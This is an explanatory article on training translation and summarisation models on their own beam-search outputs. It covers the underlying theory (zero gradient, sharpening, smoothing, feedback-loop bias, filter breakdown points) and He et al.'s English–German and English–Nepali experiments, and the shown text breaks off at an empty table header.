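# Training a text generator on its own beam-search outputs: when it helps and when it reinforces errors

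## How a model is trained on its own outputs

Self-training is a machine-learning method in which a model produces outputs for a set of inputs and then trains on those outputs as if they were correct answers. Engineers were already analysing the idea for pattern detectors in the 1960s. In text generation tasks such as translation and summarisation, the outputs are whole sentences, and developers often obtain them with beam search, a procedure that looks for text the model considers highly probable. Producing these targets takes only computing time, while human-written ones need translators or editors, so the method is attractive wherever human text is scarce. However, the outputs contain mistakes, and training on a mistake makes the model more likely to repeat it.

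### Probabilities and training

A conditional text generator takes an input text x, such as an English sentence or a news article, and assigns a probability to every possible output text y. It does this token by token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, given the input and the tokens already written. The probability of a complete output is the product of these numbers:

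p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Ordinary training uses real data, meaning inputs paired with human-written targets. Training reduces the cross-entropy, which for a single target y with input x is −log p(y | x), the sum over positions of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target's token. A token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to this sum, and one given probability 0.05 adds 3.0. Each training step raises the probability of the target's tokens and, because the probabilities at each position must sum to one, lowers the total probability of the alternatives by the same amount.

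This formula does not depend on who wrote y, so a developer can replace the human-written target with a model-written one, called a pseudo-target, and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, describe training on model-written translations as the usual procedure run on a new data set.

### Greedy decoding, sampling and beam search

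A decoding method turns the model's probabilities into text. Checking every possible output to find the most probable one is infeasible because the number of outputs grows exponentially with length. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at each step. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, sometimes after removing the unlikely ones. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial outputs at each step, extends them to produce the candidates for the next step, and finally returns the best complete output it found. Greedy decoding is beam search with k = 1.

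In a two-token example, the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The best continuation of A has probability 0.5, so the best output beginning with A has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The best continuation of B has probability 0.9, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding picks A at the first step and returns the output with probability 0.30. Beam search with a beam width of two keeps both A and B after the first step, compares the total probabilities after the second, and returns the output that begins with B. Sampling would produce that output about 36% of the time, the best A output 30%, and other outputs 34%.

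In real translation the top output holds far less of the probability. Kim and Rush found that the greedy output accounted for an average of 1.3% of the model's distribution in German–English translation and 2.3% in Thai–English. All five candidates from a beam of five together accounted for only 2.8% and 3.8%. The candidates in a beam also tend to resemble one another, and *Don't Throw Away Data* (2024), a paper on training small translation models, suggests that a handful of them therefore offers little meaningful variation to learn from. So a model that learns from its own beam outputs is trained on one high-probability text per input rather than a fair sample of what it could have written. Training then moves probability towards that already likely text, which is called sharpening.

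### The algorithm and its variants

*Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic procedure, which needs a set L of real input-target pairs and a usually larger set U of inputs without targets.

1. Train a base model on L.
2. Run the model on the inputs in U and pair each input with the model's output.
3. Select a subset S of these pairs, which may be all of them.
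4. Train a new model on S and L.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new model, and stop when the results converge or after a fixed number of rounds.

The model that produced the outputs, q, stays frozen during a round while a model p is trained on them. The loss on the pseudo-targets is the average of −log p(y | x) over inputs x from U and outputs y drawn from q. Sampling from q gives an unbiased estimate of that average. Beam search biases the estimate because it replaces the random sample with one high-probability output.

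The five steps leave many choices open, and much of the later evidence depends on how researchers made them. One choice is where the inputs come from. They can be new, as in the procedure above, or they can come from the training set. Inputs from the training set already have human-written targets, which the pseudo-targets replace or compete with, and training adds no outside text.

Developers also choose which outputs to train on. Traditionally they kept those to which the model assigned the highest log-probability, though He et al. preferred to keep everything. Unlike a filter based on the model's own score, one that uses a human reference or an external checker adds information from outside the model.

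The number of rounds matters because from the second round on, the model generating the pseudo-targets has already trained on pseudo-targets. An error that survives the first round can reappear in the next round's training data, which creates a feedback loop. In each round, the developer must also decide whether to start the new model from the old one's parameters or from random ones. Starting from random parameters makes a gain harder to interpret, because the second training run might have found better parameters even without the pseudo-targets.

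Finally, the training schedule can be separate or mixed. In a separate schedule, the model trains on pseudo-targets first and real data afterwards, so training ends on human text. In a mixed schedule, or joint training, the model trains on both in one stage, and the developer has to set their relative weight. When the inputs come from the training set, mixing also gives the model two targets for the same input. Kim and Rush saw this as a difficulty because they found that the human translation and the beam output were often quite different.

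### Distillation and back-translation

Two related techniques also use model-written text in training, and their successes can be mistaken for those of self-training. In knowledge distillation, a large model, the teacher, writes the targets for a smaller one, the student. Kim and Rush trained a translation network with four layers of 1,000 units, ran beam search with it over the training inputs, and trained networks of two layers and 500 or fewer units on the results. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. This method is still standard. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) describes it as one of two main families in translation, the other being to match the teacher's full probabilities token by token. The procedure is very close to self-training on old inputs, but the student's targets come from a stronger model, so its improvement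 is weak evidence that a model can gain from its own outputs.

In back-translation, the model-generated text is the input and the human text is the target. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) used a reverse model to translate 3.6 million German sentences without English counterparts into English, then trained an English–German system on these pairs mixed with real ones. Errors in the machine-written English could make the input odd, but the system never learned to imitate them because the German targets were all human text. In self-training, the errors are in the text that the model learns to write. Back-translation raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human translations, by 2.8 to 3.7 points across English–German and German–English.

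### What BLEU and ROUGE measure

Much of the evidence on self-training consists of BLEU scores for translations and ROUGE scores for summaries. Both are based on the number of n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that an output shares with one or more human-written references.

BLEU rests on precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), showed how easily plain precision goes wrong: an output consisting of "the" seven times over scores 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat". They therefore clip the count. No single reference contains "the" more than twice, so the output gets 2/7. BLEU computes clipped precisions p₁ to p₄ for runs of one to four words over the whole test set and combines them:

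BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output's total length c exceeds the reference length r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. This prevents a system from scoring well by outputting only the few words most likely to be correct. Scores originally ranged from 0 to 1, but researchers now usually multiply them by 100. The result is not a percentage of correct sentences. On one test of about 500 sentences, a human translator scored 35 against four references and only 26 against two. Scores from different test sets are therefore hard to compare, and the useful comparison is between two systems on the same test.

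*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) defines a family of scores that mainly measure recall, which is how much of the reference appears in the output. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared single words and word pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares one word pair with the reference, even though the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L scores them 0.75 and 0.5, so it ranks the correct candidate higher but still gives the reversed one half the maximum score.

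Word overlap can also penalize correct output. Papineni and colleagues pointed out that "East Asian economy" scores much lower if the references all read "economy of East Asia", and they expected such accidents to cancel out only over a large test set. For self-training, it is more worrying that word overlap can miss real errors. A model could become more fluent and gain several points while making one particular error, such as dropping a negation, more often, because that error would barely lower the score.

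Specialists have complained about this for years. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) compared automatic scores with expert ratings of translations and found that neural metrics, which use trained models to judge quality, were better and more robust than BLEU. Yet 61.8% of translation papers from 2025 still used BLEU, while 39.0% used COMET, a well-known neural metric, according to *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods. The survey also warns that a summary can resemble its reference and still be factually wrong. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) collects many studies in which automatic scores agreed poorly or inconsistently with human judgments, including a 2008 study that found a low correlation for ROUGE on meeting summaries.

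Even a better metric can give biased scores once developers use it to choose outputs. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) cautions that automatic scores may favour systems that re-rank their candidate translations, and it leaves the yearly competition's official ranking to human judges. A similar bias is likely if developers filter pseudo-targets with a metric and then report the improvement on that metric or a similar one. Filtering also requires judging each sentence, which is harder than judging a whole system. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), large language models did well at judging systems, but older metrics that use a human reference translation outperformed them on single segments.

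### Early history and the puzzle

The earliest analysis that researchers usually cite is Scudder's *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (1965), which studied a machine that learns to detect an unknown, fixed pattern in noise. With a teacher to tell it when the pattern is present, the machine converges to the best possible detector. If it learns from its own decisions instead, it doesn't reach that optimum, but it performs almost as well in any practical case.

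Later writers were more wary. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), the opening chapter of a standard book on learning from partly labelled data, traces self-training through Scudder and two other early papers and calls it unsatisfactory that the effect depends so much on the learning method inside the loop. If that method only minimises the number of wrong labels, self-training changes nothing, because a classifier makes no errors on labels it produced. If the method instead places the boundary far from any data point, the unlabelled points shift the boundary, which helps when the classes form separate clusters. In general, unlabelled inputs provide information about how inputs are distributed, which is useful only if that distribution is related to the right outputs. Otherwise accuracy can fall.

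When He and colleagues took up self-training, the common view was that it works only if a good fraction of the model's predictions are correct, and otherwise reinforces its mistakes. That condition seems harder to meet for text, because a classifier's label is often exactly right, while a weak translation model's output can be very far from what a human would write. Earlier attempts in translation had brought limited gains. In one of them, from 2016, Jiajun Zhang and Chengqing Zong did not let the pseudo-targets change the decoder, the part of the network that writes the output, for fear of damaging it.

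A translation model that He and colleagues trained on its own translations gained about three BLEU points over three rounds. This is surprising because back-translation supplies human-written targets and distillation supplies a stronger teacher, but a model that trains on its own translations seems to receive nothing new, so its errors should persist or grow. The mathematics appears to support this expectation, since the expected gradient is zero at the start when a model continues from its old parameters and trains on samples from itself.

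## What mathematical analysis predicts

Under ideal conditions, a model trained on fair samples of its own outputs does not change on average, because the expected gradient is zero. This result has a short proof and is a useful baseline. Real self-training departs from those conditions in several ways, each of which can change the model. Other results describe how the model changes, how far a bias can grow over repeated rounds, and how many errors a filter can let through before training fails. Most of these hold only for systems much simpler than a translation model.

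### Why fair samples leave a model unchanged

He and colleagues write the loss on pseudo-targets as

L(θ) = −E_x E_y [log p_θ(y | x)], with y drawn from p_θ*

Here E denotes an average, x an input without a human-written target, θ* the parameters of the frozen model that generates the outputs, and θ the parameters being trained. When training continues from the frozen model, θ starts at θ*, so the gradient of L at θ* determines the first step.

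For a single input, the average over outputs is a sum in which each output has the weight p(y | x). The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. At θ = θ* the weight equals the divisor, so they cancel:

Σ p(y | x) × ∇p(y | x) / p(y | x) = Σ ∇p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero. He et al. state the reason differently, noting that the average log-probability is highest when the model being trained matches the distribution that produced the data, and at θ* it already does.

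For example, suppose an input has only two possible outputs, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and a single parameter s sets these probabilities through p(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A target A pushes s up in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and a target B, the rarer output, pushes it down harder, in proportion to 0.6. Since A turns up 60% of the time and B 40%, the average push is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

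Beam search upsets this balance because it returns A every time, so nothing offsets the increases in A's probability. Truncated sampling, which removes unlikely tokens before drawing, has a similar but milder effect. If three outputs have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and truncation removes the last, the other two appear 67% and 33% of the time, and training moves the model's probabilities towards those figures.

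The proof also fails, for a different reason, when training adds noise. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step but is not used when generating the targets. The network being trained therefore differs from the one that wrote the targets, even when both have the same parameters. Training each reduced network to reproduce the full network's output pushes the reduced networks towards agreement. Input noise has a similar effect. He et al. replace log p(y | x) in the loss with log p(y | x′), where x′ is a copy of x with some words dropped, masked or shuffled. The old model may well give a different output for x′ than for x, so there is still something to learn from the targets.

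The proof also applies only at θ*. A model that starts from new random parameters has a large gradient, and training may stop at a different solution even though the old distribution would still fit the data best. He et al. found a gain even when they continued training from the old parameters, so new starting weights can't fully explain it. When they used sampled targets and switched dropout off, the model's score stayed close to the baseline, as the derivation predicts.

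Finally, the gradient is zero only on average, so training on a finite sample can still change the model. Among ten samples from the two-output model, the share of A has a standard deviation of 0.15, and among a thousand, 0.015. If each new model fits its sample exactly and then generates the next one, the share changes randomly from round to round until it reaches 0 or 1. It then stays there, because the model assigns no probability to an output absent from its training data. Starting from 0.6, the process ends with only A in 60% of cases and only B in 40%. Even fair sampling therefore eventually eliminates variety. Larger samples slow this drift, which doesn't systematically favour the more probable output.

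### Sharpening

Training on top-choice targets favours the model's most probable output. If an input has two possible outputs, A and B, and every target is A, the loss is −log p(A), which keeps falling until p(A) reaches 1 and p(B) reaches 0. Sampling at a low temperature, a setting that exaggerates the differences between probabilities, leads to the same result more slowly. If each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, p(A) rises from 0.6 to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96.

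Suppose a model gives output A a probability of 0.6 and output B a probability of 0.4, one of the two is correct, and training on beam-search outputs sharpens the distribution until the model always produces A. If A is correct, the share of correct samples rises from 60% to 100%. If B is correct, it falls from 40% to zero, and drawing more samples can no longer recover the right answer. Over many inputs, the result depends on how often the more probable output is correct. If every input has the same 0.6 and 0.4 split and the more probable output is correct for 70% of inputs, sharpening raises the accuracy of sampled outputs from 54% to 70%. If it is correct for only 40%, accuracy drops from 48% to 40%. At 50%, accuracy doesn't change.

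Sharpening on this input helps only users who sample, because greedy decoding returns A both before and after training. To improve greedy output, self-training must either find outputs that greedy decoding misses or change the model's behaviour on other inputs.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, built a theory around the search for missed outputs. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that self-training can't create information the model lacks, but the model may contain information that is hard to use. Computing the probability of a given output is easy, whereas finding the most probable output is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Sharpening does this search during training so that the model can later produce the result directly.

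A model is called (ε, δ)-sharpened if, for all but a fraction ε of inputs, it gives at least 1 − δ of the probability to the output that the original model rated most probable. If the model gives this output a probability above 0.5, greedy decoding is certain to find it. The output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so each of those must also exceed 0.5, which makes the correct token the most probable choice at every step.

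The fine-tuning method they analyse draws N outputs per input, keeps the one with the highest probability and trains on it. Its cost depends on the coverage coefficient:

C = E_x [1 / p(y* | x)]

where y* is the most probable output for x. If y* has probability 0.01 for every input, C is 100, and on average the model produces y* once in a hundred samples. The number of samples needed per input grows in proportion to C/ε. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws samples and reads off their probabilities needs a total that grows roughly in proportion to C. For long texts, C can be exponentially large. Beam search is a cheaper heuristic for the same search, but it comes with no guarantee of finding y* or even an output nearly as probable.

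The proof assumes that the trained model can represent the distribution of the selected outputs. It also concerns only probability, so experiments must determine whether the most probable output is a good one. Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing 50 answers per question and fine-tuning on the most probable. For the small language model Phi3.5-Mini, accuracy rose by 19% relative to the original model's greedy answers on MATH, a set of difficult maths problems, but by only 1.8% on the easier school problems of GSM8k. These figures are probably overestimates, because the researchers chose combinations of model and task that looked promising and reported the best point in each training run. In related tests without training, selecting by probability sometimes made answers worse. Some models were too weak for their probabilities to be a useful guide, and in other cases selection favoured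 short answers that skipped the necessary reasoning.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, followed sharpening over many steps. They analysed a form of reinforcement learning that draws several answers to a question, takes a majority vote and rewards the answers that agree with it. A penalty of strength β keeps the new model close to the previous one. If each step fully optimised the reward, the probability p of the majority answer would become

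p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a probability of 0.6 grows to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 in three steps. In practice, each update produces only part of that increase. The paper's theorem shows that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1, and that of every other answer to 0, provided that the majority never changes and every update raises its probability. The theorem therefore assumes that the majority answer's probability rises, though the paper's experiments support this assumption.

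In one of those experiments, they trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a reward based on the model's own log-probabilities. The greedy answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems, and training strengthened the initial preference on the other 22. But when they trained on problems for which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, the model's answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. In longer runs on a large problem set, accuracy first rose and then fell under nearly all settings. The fall may come at a different point when fine-tuning on beam outputs, because reinforcement learning keeps drawing new answers from the changing model, whereas a round of self-training uses fixed targets.

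*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists two conditions under which training on confidence is informative. The original model must already give useful probability to good answers, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the inputs in question. A translation model can meet both conditions on most sentences but fail on those containing "not", if it gives the highest probability to a translation that omits the negation. Sharpening would then reinforce that error while improving the other translations, so the average score could rise.

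### Smoothing and noisy labels

The two-output example treats each input separately. A real model has limited flexibility, so it fits a compromise across many examples, and that compromise can be more accurate than the targets it was fitted to.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, studied what happens when a regression model, which predicts a number, is retrained on its own predictions for the original inputs. The fit includes a regulariser, a penalty on complicated functions, so the predictions differ from the targets and retraining on them changes the model again.

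The analysis splits the targets into components, each with a value d that is large for patterns the model fits easily. Training multiplies each component by d/(d + c), where c depends on the strength of the penalty, and each round of retraining does so again. If c stays at 1, a component with d = 9 shrinks to 0.9 of its original size after the first training, 0.81 after one round of retraining and 0.66 after three. A component with d = 1 shrinks to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.06 at the same stages. In the full analysis, c changes from round to round, but components with small d still shrink faster.

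If the components that retraining removes are mostly noise, the first rounds reduce overfitting. Later rounds also remove real patterns, and eventually the solution collapses to zero everywhere. Consistent with this, Mobahi and colleagues saw the test accuracy of image classifiers rise and then fall over successive rounds. A model that fits its targets exactly gains nothing from retraining, because its predictions are the same as the targets.

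This theory covers predictions that are averages or full probabilities. A beam output is more like a hard label, which records only the top choice. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, proved that retraining on its own hard labels can improve a two-class linear classifier when some of the original labels have been randomly flipped. The classifier averages over many examples, so it tends to get points far from the class boundary right even where the given label was wrong, and its labels can be more accurate than the original ones. In their illustration, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the classes were far apart but did not help when they were close together. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, also attribute most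 of the gain in a two-class problem to hard labels removing noise, and they found the largest gains with moderately sized datasets.

Human translations contain mistakes, so a text generator might also benefit from training on its own outputs. However, the proof by Das and colleagues assumes that each label is wrong independently of the others. Averaging removes errors that vary randomly between training examples, but it preserves an error that many examples share.

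Whether further smoothing helps depends on how much the model smooths already. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, made this exact for linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Their student, a second model of the same kind, trains on the original inputs with weight 1 − ξ on the real labels and weight ξ on the predictions of the first model, the teacher. Let R be the teacher's average squared error on new data, S the error of a student trained only on predictions, and K the average product of their errors. The best weight is

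ξ* = (R − K) / (R + S − 2K)

If R = 1.0, S = 1.2 and K = 1.05, the best weight ξ* is −0.5, which reduces the error to 0.975. A negative weight moves the student away from the teacher's predictions, and it is best when the teacher's penalty is already too strong. When the penalty is too weak, ξ* is positive and moving toward the predictions helps.

Dang and colleagues prove that the best weight always improves on the teacher, except where a tiny change in the penalty would neither raise nor lower the teacher's error. This result relies on allowing negative weights. Ordinary self-training can't use them, so it would do harm in some of the cases the theorem covers.

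*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) considers a student that has only fresh inputs and the teacher's predictions for them. The student can outperform the teacher or do substantially worse. Combining the two models' predictions with the best weight improves on the teacher in almost every case, but the fresh inputs and the teacher's outputs don't contain enough information to determine that weight. A small set of real labels is enough to estimate it. More unlabelled data can't replace those labels, and in some settings it makes the combined predictions worse.

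### How far a bias can grow

The effects described so far can be shown with a single round or a fixed set of inputs. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied what happens when model-labelled examples keep entering the training data alongside new human-labelled ones.

One example is a set of photographs of female healthcare workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A classifier that always picks the more probable label labels everyone a nurse and is right two-thirds of the time, which is the best possible accuracy. A classifier that samples labels in proportion to their probabilities is right only (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9 of the time, but it preserves the balance of the data by labeling about two-thirds of the workers as nurses. The first classifier's labels are more accurate, but they distort the next training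 set by leaving out doctors.

Taori and Hashimoto track such distortions with a statistic, for example the share of nurse labels. They call a training method consistently calibrated with error δ if the statistic's value in the model's predictions differs from its value in the training data by at most δ on average. This must hold for any labelling of the same kind of inputs. A sampler that has learned the correct probabilities has δ = 0. The top-choice classifier is off by 1/3 on the photographs and would be off by almost 1/2 if the two jobs were nearly equally common.

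The process starts with human-labelled data. Each round adds m human-labelled and k model-labelled examples, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. The stability theorem limits how far the model's predictions can drift from the human data, however many rounds take place:

drift ≤ (m + k)/m × δ

To derive the factor, suppose the training data have drifted by b. The model adds at most δ, so the k new model labels have drifted by up to b + δ, while the m new human labels have not drifted. The drift of the data stops growing when b equals the average drift of the new examples, k(b + δ)/(m + k), which gives b = kδ/m. The model trained on these data can add another δ, for a total drift of (m + k)δ/m.

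If half the new examples come from the model, a calibration error of two percentage points can grow by a factor of at most 2, to four points. If 80% come from the model, it can grow by a factor of at most 5, to ten points. Without any new human data, the bound is infinite.

A large initial dataset delays the growth. With 50,000 human-labelled examples at the start and 5,000 new examples per round, the more precise version of the theorem gives factors of about 1.7 and 2.5 after 90 rounds. Taori and Hashimoto tested this set-up on images, half of which showed dogs. The share of dog predictions rose by only 0.3 points with 50% model-labelled data and 0.8 points with 80%, well within the bounds. Overall accuracy improved as the dataset grew, so a model can get better even as its bias increases somewhat.

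When the initial calibration error is large, the bound is useless. For the nurse photographs, the bound would allow the share of nurses to rise by 2/3 or 5/3, although a rise of only 1/3 would bring it to 100%. Something similar happened in a task that included labelling the gender of people in photographs of activities. In the categories Taori and Hashimoto examined, 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model already predicted female 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that rate was 95% when the model labelled half the new data and 97% when it labelled 80%.

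The theorem assumes that inputs always come from the same distribution and that calibration error doesn't grow with the dataset. For simplicity, the proof also draws a fresh dataset in each round instead of adding to the old one. A text loop can violate the assumption about inputs if model-written text later serves as a prompt or as text to translate. The bound is hard to apply because δ has to cover every labelling that might arise, and Taori and Hashimoto could only estimate it from the first model's error. With beam search, repetition in a small language model grew beyond the bound calculated from that estimate. The theorem also concerns only one average at a time, so the share of nurses can stay constant while the labels on individual photographs become less accurate.

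### How many errors a filter can let through

Adding human data dilutes the model's errors, and selection tries to remove them before training. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good the selection has to be. In their setting, a generator assigns examples to one of two classes, a checker decides which examples to keep, and a new classifier trains only on those. Three probabilities determine the outcome:

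- p is the probability that the generator's label is wrong.
- φ is the probability that the checker keeps an example with a correct label.
- ψ is the probability that the checker keeps an example with a wrong label.

They define the breakdown point as

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, the new classifier always agrees with the best possible one if p is below p*. If p is above p*, it never agrees, because it has learned the exact opposite of the true classes.

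The classifier fails at this jump because wrong labels become the majority of what the checker keeps. Of all generated examples, a share (1 − p)φ is correct and kept, and a share pψ is wrong and kept. These shares are equal when p = φ/(φ + ψ), which is another way of writing p*.

| Checker | φ | ψ | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keeps all correct and half of wrong outputs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
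| Perfect checker | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a generator gets 600 of 1,000 labels wrong. Without selection, training fails because most labels are wrong. The checker that removes half the errors leaves 400 correct and 300 wrong labels, so 57% are now correct, which in theory is enough for a perfect classifier. Only the ratio of ψ (the share of wrong examples kept) to φ (the share of correct examples kept) matters. A strict checker that keeps 10% of correct and 5% of wrong examples therefore has the same breakdown point of 0.67, and discarding so many correct examples does no harm when data are unlimited.

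These conclusions depend heavily on the setting. The proof covers linear classifiers, two equally common classes and a family of well-behaved input distributions, such as Gaussian clusters. It also assumes that the checker's decisions on different examples are independent. Text doesn't fit these assumptions, since a translation can be partly right and can be wrong in many ways. A generator with 49% faulty sentences shouldn't be expected to become flawless by training on its unfiltered outputs, even though it meets the formula's 0.5 threshold.

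Even for linear classifiers, the jump from total success to total failure appears only in the limit of infinite data. In simulations with finite data, Feng and colleagues found that a weak checker worked best with about 10,000 selected examples and that adding more made the result worse. Checkers with a higher p* still produced better classifiers, as well as better networks for computing the eigenvalues of matrices. This suggests that p* is useful for comparing checkers before training, but that its exact value should not be treated as a safety limit.

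The formula also shows why a checker should make different mistakes from the generator. If the generator checks its labels by predicting them again with the same top-choice rule, it accepts all of them, so φ and ψ are both 1 and p* stays at 0.5, as it would without selection. A filter based on the model's own log-probability can do better only if correct outputs pass it more often than wrong ones.

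## Machine translation: what produces the gain and which errors are passed on

The zero-gradient derivation predicts that a model trained on fair samples of its own output, without added noise, will change little. He and colleagues tested this on English–German translation by changing one part of the method at a time. They used 100,000 sentence pairs from a standard collection of 3.9 million as real data and kept only the English side of the other 3.8 million. A Transformer, the usual type of network for translation, scored 15.6 BLEU after training on the real pairs. It then translated the 3.8 million English sentences by beam search with a beam width of five. The next model trained first on these translations alone (pseudo-training) and then on the 100,000 real pairs (fine-tuning).

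One round raised the score to 17.9 when the new model started from random parameters and to 17.5 when it continued from the old ones. The model that started from random parameters had already reached 16.8 after pseudo-training, before it was trained on any human translations, which was higher than the score of the model that generated all its targets.

### Beam search, dropout and input noise

To find the cause, He and colleagues continued training from the old parameters. During pseudo-training, they varied how the old model produced the targets and whether dropout was on. Every model used dropout during fine-tuning and decoded the test set with beam search.

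| Targets produced by | Dropout in pseudo-training | BLEU after pseudo-training | BLEU after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | On | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Sampling | On | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Beam search | Off | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| Sampling | Off | 15.5 | 16.0 |

The derivation covers the case in the last row. There, pseudo-training left the score almost unchanged at 15.5, and the later rise to 16.0 came from further training on real data. Replacing sampling with beam search added 0.3 points without dropout and 0.5 with it. Dropout added 1.0 point with sampled targets and 1.2 with beam outputs, so it explains most of the gain. Differences of a few tenths deserve little weight here, because lowering the baseline's learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.0002 reduced its score by 0.6 points.

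Training on randomly damaged copies of the inputs, which He and colleagues call noisy self-training, raised the score after one round to 17.9 without dropout and 19.3 with it, so noise in the input complements the noise that dropout adds inside the network. Paraphrases, made by translating the English into German and back, worked about as well as random damage. When the researchers varied the share of blanked words up to 80%, intermediate levels gave the best results.

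Over three rounds, noisy self-training gained about 6 points, twice as much as self-training without noise. It scored 21.4, compared with 20.5 for back-translation, which used 3.8 million German sentences instead of English ones.

English–Nepali was a harder test of the common view that self-training needs mostly correct predictions. The baseline had 560,000 real pairs but scored only 4.8 BLEU, so most of its translations must have been poor. Noisy self-training on 5 million English sentences from Wikipedia still raised the score to 6.5, the same as back-translation. The two methods helped on different sentences:

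| Original language of the test sentences | Baseline | Noisy self-training | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.7 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Nepali | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Self-training added English text and did best on sentences that English speakers had written. Back-translation added Nepali text and did best on the rest. So part of the benefit seems to depend on whether the extra inputs resemble the text the model will later translate. A score of 6.5 is still very low, so the experiment shows that a weak model can improve, but not that it becomes usable.

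The gain was smaller with plenty of real data. A larger model trained on all 3.9 million English–German pairs improved from 28.3 to 29.3 with 20 million additional English sentences. When He and colleagues varied the amount of real data, the gain was largest at intermediate sizes.

### How smoothing corrects some errors and spreads others

Dropout normally prevents overfitting to human targets, but it is less clear why it should help a model improve by training on its own outputs. He et al. suggest that noise such as dropout makes the model smoother, meaning it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. They checked this on a toy task in which a small network reads two integers between 0 and 99 and writes their sum digit by digit.

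There are 10,000 possible pairs of integers. The researchers trained the network on 250 of them with correct sums, had it label another 4,000, and tested it on 5,000. They chose 250 because 500 examples were already enough for perfect addition, and they wanted a model as far from perfect as a typical translation system.

They measured smoothness by looking at each pair together with its immediate neighbours. For 40 + 25, for example, this gives nine pairs, from 39 + 24 to 41 + 26, whose correct sums range from 63 to 67 and have a standard deviation of about 1.2. The baseline's answers varied far more, with an average standard deviation of 9.1.

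| Model | Standard deviation among neighbours | Average test error after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| Self-training | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Noisy self-training | 7.3 | 4.5 |

The noise in the last row came from swapping the two integers, which also made the network's answers depend less on their order. The average gap between its answers to a + b and b + a fell from 9.8 to 8.2.

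Smoothing can repair an isolated mistake. Suppose the network answers 95 for 40 + 25 but gives roughly correct answers for the eight neighbouring pairs. During pseudo-training it has to reproduce all nine answers while dropout disables different parts of it at each step. This makes an exception hard to maintain, so the answer for 40 + 25 tends to move towards those of its neighbours. The same process damages a correct answer that has wrong neighbours. He et al. plotted the errors over the grid of integer pairs and found both repairs and damage. They concluded that smoothing alone does not guarantee improvement during pseudo-training, though it helped the later fine-tuning stage on every dataset they tried.

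A translation model that mistranslates a word in one sentence but gets it right in many similar ones should therefore benefit from training on its own outputs. If it makes the same mistake in all of them, those outputs contain no correct translation of the word to learn from. The theory of noisy labels leads to the same conclusion.

The analogy is imperfect because neighbouring sentences can have opposite meanings, whereas neighbouring sums are always close in value. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one word. If input noise deletes "not" from the English but the German target keeps the negation, the model is trained to write a negation that nothing in its input supports. He et al. reported BLEU, which such an error would barely change, so their results don't show whether noisy self-training made the translation of negation worse.

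### New inputs and inputs the model has already seen

Self-training in these experiments used millions of English sentences that the model had never seen. A developer without that extra data might run the training sentences through the model again and add its outputs as targets. He et al. tested something close to this by applying noisy self-training to the original 100,000 inputs.

| Inputs for pseudo-training (all with noise) | Targets | BLEU after fine-tuning | Change from baseline |
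|---|---|---|---|
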